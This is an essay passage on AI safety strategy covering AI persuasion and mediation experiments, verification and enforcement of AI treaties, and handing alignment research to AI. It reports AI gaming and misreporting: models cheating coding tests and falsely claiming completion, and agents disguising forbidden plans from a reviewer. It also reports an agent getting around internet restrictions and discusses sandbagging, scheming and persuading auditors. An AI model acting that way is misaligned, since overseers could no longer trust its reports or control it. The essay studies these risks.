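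| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters an advantage. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to it by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to their message length and writing speed. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54.

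In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results are weaker support for using AI to explain the danger than they seem, because the AI's advantage had little to do with truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied. A company that opposed limits on AI could therefore use the same method. The companies that supply the models could also decide which positions the models will argue for, including in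 a dispute over slowing AI development, where the companies would have a stake in the outcome.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

An AI could easily reach many people. Talking with 10 million people for fourteen minutes each would take about 2.3 million hours, which no campaign could staff with debaters. If the results carried over to ordinary life, average agreement would be about two points higher some months later, which could decide a close vote in one country. Repeated conversations might do more, but nobody has tested that. Yudkowsky still looks right about the size of the change, because public opinion is only one of many things that influence governments, and even a convinced public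 has no direct control over a laboratory abroad.

### Reaching an agreement

Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election. The members then rank the best drafts themselves, criticise the winner and vote again on revised versions.

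Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine on British participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In each of 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as a rival mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

The researchers also measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. It rose by about eight points after deliberation with the machine. A five-person group that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so eight points is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't move closer together. But statements by human mediators seemed to have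 a similar effect when they beat the machine's, so mediation in general may explain the increase.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. A dispute over AI between governments that have already committed money and prestige to winning may resemble Brexit more than prison policy.

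The experiments used groups of no more than five. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, then combining the groups' statements in two further rounds. People could check the statement at each stage, but they could not easily tell whether a single summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a machine that seeks approval from a large group may write something bland. That would be a serious fault in a treaty, since governments can sign a vague limit on AI and each interpret it differently.

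Other critics question the goal or the public's willingness to take part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together for themselves. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that a faster mediator doesn't save participants any reading or writing, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save people time, but they might feel less bound by the result.

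In bargaining, unlike in writing a joint statement, each side wants to give up as little as it can. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. An AI played the buyer. The mediator was either an AI or one of 50 inexperienced people, and some disputes had no mediator. The buyer cared most about a refund, so a seller who cared most about removing a bad review could give the refund in exchange for the removal, and both would gain. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human ones and proposed more such trades, but the evidence that they also produced better deals was marginal.

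AI mediators could be told what each side wants, which rival governments normally hide from each other. Forethought suggests that an AI could process such secrets while keeping them completely confidential. Suppose one government would accept a pause of up to 18 months and another insists on at least 12, but neither wants to reveal its figure first. An AI given both figures could propose 15 months. Each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the AI, and might want to verify its software.

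Even a perfect mediator can find only agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement. A government that would like everyone to stop may still refuse to sign if it expects the other side to cheat.

### Checking compliance

Training a frontier model requires physical chips that inspectors can look for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, so that they could halt frontier AI together if they decided to. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which has moved much of its effort from technical research to policy.

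Part of the monitoring covers computers that their owners have declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network connections and records the traffic, so that inspectors can later check the owner's account of what the cluster did. Both sides must be able to trust the device, though they may not trust each other's chips.

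The proposal doesn't cover detecting undeclared computers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such detection a critical challenge for AI agreements. It examines whether a state could train large models under the sea, and whether heat, sound or visible traces would reveal the site.

AI could help find hidden computing clusters by comparing satellite images with records of electricity use, construction and chip sales. Suppose ten of 10,000 large industrial sites contain a hidden cluster. A system that catches 90% of the real clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites would produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Inspectors would have to visit about 109 sites to find nine clusters, and governments might object to being accused so often without cause. If better AI cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, there would be about ten false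 alarms, and nearly half the visits would find a cluster.

AI might also carry out inspections. A human inspector who searches a data centre may learn trade or military secrets and can't forget them. Forethought proposes AI inspectors that both sides trust not to leak what they see. The inspector could report only whether the owner had broken a rule, which might persuade governments to allow inspections they would otherwise refuse. This seems to be the strongest case for AI in any of the four jobs, because lack of trust can prevent an agreement that every party wants.

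### What detection can't do

Detecting a violation matters only if something happens next. Let *g* be what a state expects to gain by cheating, *p* the chance that others detect it, and *F* the cost of the penalty it then expects. If the state cares only about the expected result, it complies when

*pF* > *g*.

Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating (*g*) and faces a penalty of 15 if caught (*F*). With a 50% chance of detection (*p*), the expected penalty is 7.5, so the state cheats. If AI monitoring raises the chance to 80%, the expected penalty becomes 12 and the state complies. But if *F* is only 8, the state will cheat even when it is certain to be caught. Better monitoring can raise *p* to at most 1, and it doesn't change *F*.

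A treaty's penalty may also be weaker than it appears, because other governments may hesitate to impose it on a major trading partner or a country with nuclear weapons. If a sanction would do 15 units of harm to the cheater but there is only a 40% chance that other governments will impose it, the expected penalty *F* is 6.

Inspectors also have to find the project before it succeeds. If they have a 10% chance of detecting a secret training run each month, they will detect a one-year run about 72% of the time. If better methods shorten the run to three months, the figure falls to 27%. A state that completed a very powerful AI in secret might escape the penalty.

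However, the gain a government expects from cheating depends on what it believes a powerful AI would do. It may accept almost any penalty if it believes the AI would give it control of the world, but it has no reason to build an AI that it believes would kill its own citizens, even if nobody is watching. This is the best argument for the work on public understanding, since convincing a few governments of the danger could do more to prevent cheating than a large improvement in monitoring.

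### Enforcement

Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some parts of a treaty themselves. This could make penalties for violations more certain, because they wouldn't depend on politicians being willing to act.

One mild form of AI-assisted governance would build the limits into the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of ways to verify and enforce international agreements on AI, draws on a proposal to license chips through firmware, the software built into them. A chip would work only with a valid licence, which the issuer could refuse to a violator. The firmware could be quite simple, so enforcement would not require dangerous AI. But it would not affect older chips that lack the feature, and a state with its own chip factories could leave it out.

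A stronger form would let an AI disable a forbidden data centre by breaking into its computers or attacking it physically. The AI would have to be able to defeat a state's defences, so it couldn't be safe by being too weak to do harm. It would fail the safety test for much the same reason as the machines that melt GPUs. If enforcement were automatic, monitoring errors would also lead to attacks. At the 1% error rate in the earlier example, the AI would attack about 100 sites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

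Governments could threaten sabotage without handing the decision to an AI. Barnett and Scher consider a future in which countries use such threats to hold back one another's AI projects. They rate its risk of war as high and doubt it would be stable, because stability would require each country to see what its rivals were doing and remain able to interfere. Forethought also worries about AI tools that help people make binding commitments. A state could use such a tool to commit credibly to punishing violations, but also to extort others, and states might race to make their threats first.

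### Manipulation and entrenchment

Mediation does surprisingly well on safety because it can be done with a system too weak to do much harm by itself. The Habermas Machine used versions of Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated by 2024. Tessler and colleagues report that the system's specially trained component for predicting people's preferences outperformed a much larger and newer general model.

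A stronger mediator or persuader would be more worrying because, unlike Arbital's behaviorist genie, it would need to model human minds well. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could persuade the people whose job is to audit it. A treaty negotiator might be an even better target, because the AI could then shape the rules meant to restrain it.

One reply is that operators can limit such a system. The AI that beat the debaters lost its lead when it had to write at human speed and length. The same limit would only slightly hinder a mediator helping a few diplomats over several months. But the limited AI still matched the coached debaters, and a company could run a million copies of it.

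Participants can also check a mediator's work, since they vote on each statement and can reject it. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved toward a position because the machine's statements favored it. This is reassuring about accidental bias, but less so about an AI with an aim of its own, which could wait to slant its statements until a decision mattered.

Monitoring raises a different problem, because whoever controls it might use it to keep power. Forethought warns that better tools for coordination could help cliques take power and hold it at everyone else's expense. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of a bad lock-in, such as a permanent global dictatorship, as medium under an international halt, the same as in a world with little regulation and lower than in a race by the US government to control AI alone. They favour a halt, though, and others might rate it as more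 dangerous.

Supporters can reply that a limit on computing power requires governments to watch large buildings and chip factories, which is much less intrusive than watching everyone's conversations. Several governments could also run their own monitors, so that no single government controlled the evidence. These are good answers as long as a dangerous AI needs an enormous data centre. If training methods improve until a few hundred chips are enough, inspectors will have to look inside ordinary offices and perhaps homes.

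A treaty with AI inspectors would leave governments separate and able to withdraw. It should therefore rank no higher on Arbital's list than a world government with strong monitoring, which is only a borderline case. A halt to AI development under the treaty could still improve the odds enough to qualify if governments kept it up until researchers had learned how to build AI safely.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

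In September 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies began to say publicly that they wanted to go more slowly. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment.

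Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. In the deterrence rule, the auditor may raise *p*, but *F* is little more than embarrassment because a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty.

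Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

These steps do not seem to have been weak for lack of analysis. The signatories could have written a penalty into the accord without AI. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. This suggests that an actual failure created the will to stop, at least for a while, after years of argument had not.

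Political will depends partly on analysis, though. A government may refuse a halt because it doesn't believe in the danger, wants to win, or expects others to cheat. Better forecasts might persuade a government that doesn't believe in the danger, and better inspection might persuade one that expects cheating. Neither would do much to change the mind of a government that wants to win, and one such government with enough chips is enough to make a halt fail.

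Barnett and Scher have the best answer to the complaint that the will to halt AI is missing. They want governments to build the means of halting it now, for use "if and when" the will exists. A frightening accident might create that will within days, and governments that had not yet designed inspections could lose months doing so. AI could save some of that time by helping to prepare the monitoring and draft the terms in advance. This help would be useful, but it falls short of a decisive task because people would still have to decide to halt. Barnett and Scher also call a halt an incomplete strategy, because it might take decades of research before anyone could safely resume development.

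## Handing alignment research to AI

AI might shorten those decades by doing the research. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo's candidate for a decisive task was to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Arbital's emulated researchers would do the same work, but Ngo's version doesn't require copying a brain, and AI companies are already attempting it.

Much of alignment research consists of reading, writing code, running experiments on AI models and thinking about the results. Ngo described this as solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world, and thought an AI could understand such problems deeply without being much inclined to pursue goals. He expected an AI with Einstein's ability at science to be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, because evolution adapted human brains far more to competing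 for power than to science.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that a field can have a long-term goal even if some of its researchers don't. An AI could spend a few hours on one experiment and never plan beyond it.

A commenter on the debate argued that people can already do useful work on alignment but can't carry out a drastic act such as stopping every rival, so there should be a range of ability, starting just above the human level, in which an AI does better alignment research than people and still can't do anything drastic. The commenter allowed that this range might be so narrow that AI would pass through it very quickly. An AI that can make progress on alignment may also still be unable to solve it.

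Carlsmith wants what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that would safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one. He also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do alignment research at this level, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. If so, somebody will probably have a capable enough system before humans lose control, and the difficulty will be getting honest, competent work out of it.

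### Yudkowsky's preference for nanotechnology

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's task was more dangerous than the nanomachine task. Designing nanosystems requires an AI to be superhuman at physics and chemistry, but solving alignment, he said, requires it to write AI code and model human psychology "in tremendous detail". With those two abilities, an AI could write a successor that shared its aims and persuade the people checking the code to run it. Yudkowsky also thought anyone who had aligned a system well enough for this should already have used a less well-aligned one for another decisive task.

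Yudkowsky didn't think it helped to call alignment research intellectual work, since every answer an AI gives affects the world. He expected about 98% of any first workable alignment method to consist of keeping the AI away from dangerous topics it doesn't absolutely need. An AI that studies alignment can't avoid most of those topics. He conceded that a system about as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about a system at Einstein's level, which alignment research may require.

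Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most science does, including psychology, game theory and computer security. But companies train their models on enormous amounts of internet text, which already covers all of these subjects. A developer who wanted an AI without this knowledge would have to train it very differently.

Events since 2021 have strengthened Carlsmith's reply. Companies now use AI to write AI code every day, and general models can argue more persuasively than human experts in persuasion. Keeping such models away from alignment research would add little safety while their owners use them for everything else. This doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry about much more capable systems, which would apply no matter what those systems were used for.

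### Checking a claim that an AI is aligned

A small program can check a proof even if a hostile AI wrote it, but no program can do the same for the claim that an AI won't try to take power. Nobody has stated that claim precisely enough to check, and the most direct test would be to give the AI a real chance to take power. The claim may also come from the AI it concerns, or from another AI with much the same training.

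Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A reader unsure about a string theory textbook can try to follow the equations or find out whether respected physicists wrote it. People usually do some of each. When a colleague hands you a result, you have good reason to think she was trying to get it right, so you only need to look for honest mistakes. You have much less reason to think this about an AI, so you need to check the work itself more thoroughly.

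Researchers can test the process by studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can grade physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train the AI on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which gives them some idea of what to expect on level 3. The test fails if the AI behaves well only on tasks it knows people can check.

How hard the work is to judge also depends on the kind of research. The easiest to judge is research that only has to improve a number, such as how often a model lies in a test. Ordinary science is harder, but experiments and mathematics eventually expose most mistakes. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor mathematics can settle the question in time, so people can only think and argue. He counts much alignment research as ordinary science, but working out which dangers to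 look for, or whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe, is largely conceptual.

People have a poor record at judging conceptual work. Yudkowsky, in a remark Carlsmith cites, says effective altruists have spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano about alignment. That dispute is between two humans whom Yudkowsky calls honest, whereas an AI arguing about alignment would not be human and might not be honest.

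Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first, then use that automated work to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach the right answers with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether readers who had missed the errors would catch them after hearing two AIs debate. A method that worked in such tests would deserve some trust on questions whose answers nobody knows.

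### Mistakes that nobody intended

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that the plan could end in disaster even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They imagine a series of models, each of which helps people study the next. The key result at each step is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

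If developers train an AI to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Other mistakes will be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could allow the model being tested to detect the test.

Scientists make mistakes too, but later experiments usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and the field gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory counted against it. An overoptimistic safety assessment, however, might lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

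Adding up the evidence is difficult as well. Suppose that the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and that each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rest on one theory of how models work, and that there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

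0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5.1%,

about fifty times as high, even though no single paper contains a mistake beyond the theory they share. AI researchers would make this problem worse, because copies of one model tend to share assumptions, and they can write far more papers than anyone could compare.

The risk also accumulates over the series. If each assessment had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a series of ten would have about a 40% chance of at least one such error.

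Bowkis and colleagues report cruder failures in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch most such errors fairly easily today, but they would find it harder if the task were to judge whether an experiment measured honesty.

A scheming AI would also sabotage the research deliberately. It could "sandbag", or hold back good work it is able to do, and a strict reviewer can't get that work by rejecting bad research. Carlsmith thinks people could perhaps use such an AI for a while on work they can check very well, mainly to learn how to build one that doesn't scheme. He calls this option scary and would look for a different plan first.

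### Ten failures with clear scores

The most encouraging results so far come from research in which progress can be measured by a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

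Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

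The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean across the tests, so a poor result on any one test lowered their score more than an ordinary average would have. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

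For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on an extra test the agents hadn't known about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always did better than no treatment when another AI questioned the retrained model over several turns. However, they didn't eliminate the faults. In follow-up runs on flattery, the agents with all their usual resources closed only about a quarter of the gap.

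For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. If the agents worked at an even pace over the 48 hours, they made about 20 attempts before they overtook the best human idea. The experiment is stronger evidence that AI can search quickly through possible fixes than that it has better ideas than people.

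A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment resembles the series of models that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet but hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been trying to improve scores on the same kind of audit that produced this result, so the result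 is weaker evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

That limit matters for a decisive task because people had already identified all ten faults and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is new or too rare to measure. Some faults may also appear only after a model has worked for days, which would slow a method that relies on hundreds of half-hour trials.

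### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that nobody can score automatically. They gave the main question from each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the agent's output. One question, which is close to alignment, was about the personalities that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

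Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personalities a score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also similar to those of the human researchers.

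The two agents' judgement was much worse. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when they failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to their conclusions instead of rethinking the study.

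Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no signal would. The same mistake would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where an agent might run a few weak tests for scheming, find no evidence of it and report that the model wasn't scheming.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. These findings fit the concern that Bowkis and colleagues raised better than they fit the fear of sabotage, since an AI can mislead people while reporting every experiment accurately.

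Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults, so they weren't limited to one company's model. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described how the company was using AI to speed up its own research. OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

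The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's figures for agents' working time show how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People also choose what the intern works on, so the claim is little evidence that agents now have the kind of judgement they lacked in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

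It does bear on the idea that an AI could be capable enough to do alignment research but too weak to be dangerous. Five days earlier, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so an AI had become dangerous at hacking while its developer claimed it had only an intern's ability at research. The commenter compares AI with people, who can do research but can't do anything drastic, but an AI may not gain abilities in the same order. An AI might still be able to lead alignment research before it could take over the world, which requires more than hacking, but developers can't assume that a system too weak to lead that research is too weak to do serious harm.

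### Speeding up both kinds of research

Even good automated researchers might not be enough because, as Christiano accepts, AI would speed up capability research too. Suppose that alignment needs *A* more years of work at the human pace, and that dangerous AI needs *C*. If AI speeds up alignment research by a factor *a* and capability research by a factor *c*, alignment comes first only when

*A*/*a* < *C*/*c*, or *a*/*c* > *A*/*C*.

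If solving alignment would take 20 years and dangerous AI is four years away, AI has to speed up alignment research more than five times as much as capability research for alignment to be solved first. Tripling the speed of both would cut the time to dangerous AI to 16 months. Alignment researchers would get four years' worth of work done in that time, the same amount as they would have done without the AI.

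In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter fears that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. The commenter observes that a company can ultimately judge more capable AI by objective measures such as revenue, but has to judge alignment by fallible human opinion. If an attempt at a more capable model fails, the company also loses only time and money, and can try again.

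Carlsmith takes some comfort that companies need better ways to check AI's work anyway, because they want AI to design products and look for cancer treatments, and neither is easy to score. But he worries that these methods would arrive late, after companies had used AI to speed up the research that is easiest to score.

A developer can change the ratio by assigning more of its AI to alignment, though a rival may not. The people in charge of research at OpenAI seem to see this difficulty. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when the company published its account of faster research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning that asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Carlsmith likewise thinks automated alignment research would reduce the need for restraint without removing it.

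If the research did succeed, other developers would still have to use the result. A method that cost little and worked on any model would probably spread by itself, since few companies want an AI that disobeys them, but one that slowed a model or required retraining it from scratch would spread less easily. A foreign rival would also have to decide whether to trust a safety method invented by somebody else's AI. It would have the same difficulty checking the method, and would also suspect that it contained a back door.

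Also, alignment only makes an AI do what its operators intend, so a developer who wanted to use a powerful system to seize control could adopt an alignment method and become more dangerous.

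## Whether one decisive task is needed at all

Most of the proposed tasks do badly on the sufficiency test because they would leave someone free to build a dangerous AI. This objection is serious only if Yudkowsky is right about the first two of his five premises, that rivals follow the leading developer within months or a few years and that one task must therefore stop them all.

### How closely rivals follow

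Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder, the top model has changed 17 times since GPT-4 lost the lead in early 2024, and the median model has led for about seven weeks.

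But a company often overtakes its own model. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the leading model for all but about three weeks between August 2025 and June 2026. A better measure of the gap between companies is how long it takes another company to match a new leader. Epoch's scores and release dates give these results:

| Leading model | Released | First match by another company | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
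| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 7 weeks |

In the last case, the Anthropic model scored 0.3 points lower, which is far less than the uncertainty in either score. A company may also have a stronger model that it hasn't released, so the real gaps could be longer or shorter.

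Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a little further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. It had earlier put the lag at three months and 7 points, so the gap doesn't seem to be closing. The lag also varies by skill. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models trail by about seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). One comparison of public and private tests suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost half. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that the newest open models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

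The premise that rivals follow quickly therefore looks right for present systems. It could become false if a company used its best AI to speed up its own research and kept that AI to itself.

### A process instead of an act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course and that no weak system can bring it about alone. But in 2022 he objected to relying on a single person, company or AI for the whole change. He calls the change a pivotal outcome, and distinguishes a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes it, from a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each bring about part of it.

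His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company could impose the system, or several could design the parts and governments could install them on their own territory. Critch doesn't claim that this system would be enough. He thinks a process is safer because the world doesn't change all at once, and easier because nobody has to fear that one group is about to remake it.

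Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. The challenge is fair, since somebody would have to decide which computers looked rogue. Critch could answer that each government would control only its own emitters, so nobody would hold this power over the whole world, but then any government that refused would leave a gap in coverage.

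### Planning to act alone

Critch also argues that planning a unilateral act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A developer that intends to shut down its rivals by hacking, sabotage or threats has to recruit people willing to do such things. The team will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as it grows, its members may stop trusting each other. The chief executive might wonder whether someone prepared to attack a rival for the greater good would also steal the AI on a thumb drive. If the team built a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

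Rivals would probably hear of the plan from departing staff and fear for their property, or even their safety. They might then hurry to build a powerful AI first and take more risks. For example, a plan might have a one-in-ten chance of completely removing a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the fear it causes raises the chance of catastrophe above about 56% in the other nine cases, the plan makes catastrophe more likely overall.

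Critch thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build them. He also thinks the case for acting alone overlooks that a company will probably have other surprising systems before it has AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders to win support for regulation. One reader replied that people who favour unilateral acts know this but doubt that the outsiders would act. Another suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world would need no such AI, but real plans will need some of both.

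Rob Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts harder to discuss. Even if humanity has only a 10% chance of needing a pivotal act, he wants people to spend years examining the options openly, so that a frightened team doesn't have to invent a plan at the last minute.

He also distinguishes between a policy that is less likely to cause harm and one that is less likely to be followed by harm. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. Similarly, a developer that refuses ever to act alone may cause no harm itself but still leave the world in greater danger.

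These positions are partly compatible, because most of the harms Critch describes come from a developer's intentions rather than from public debate. But a rival may find it hard to tell whether a developer is discussing an act or preparing one.

### Aligned AI in ordinary jobs

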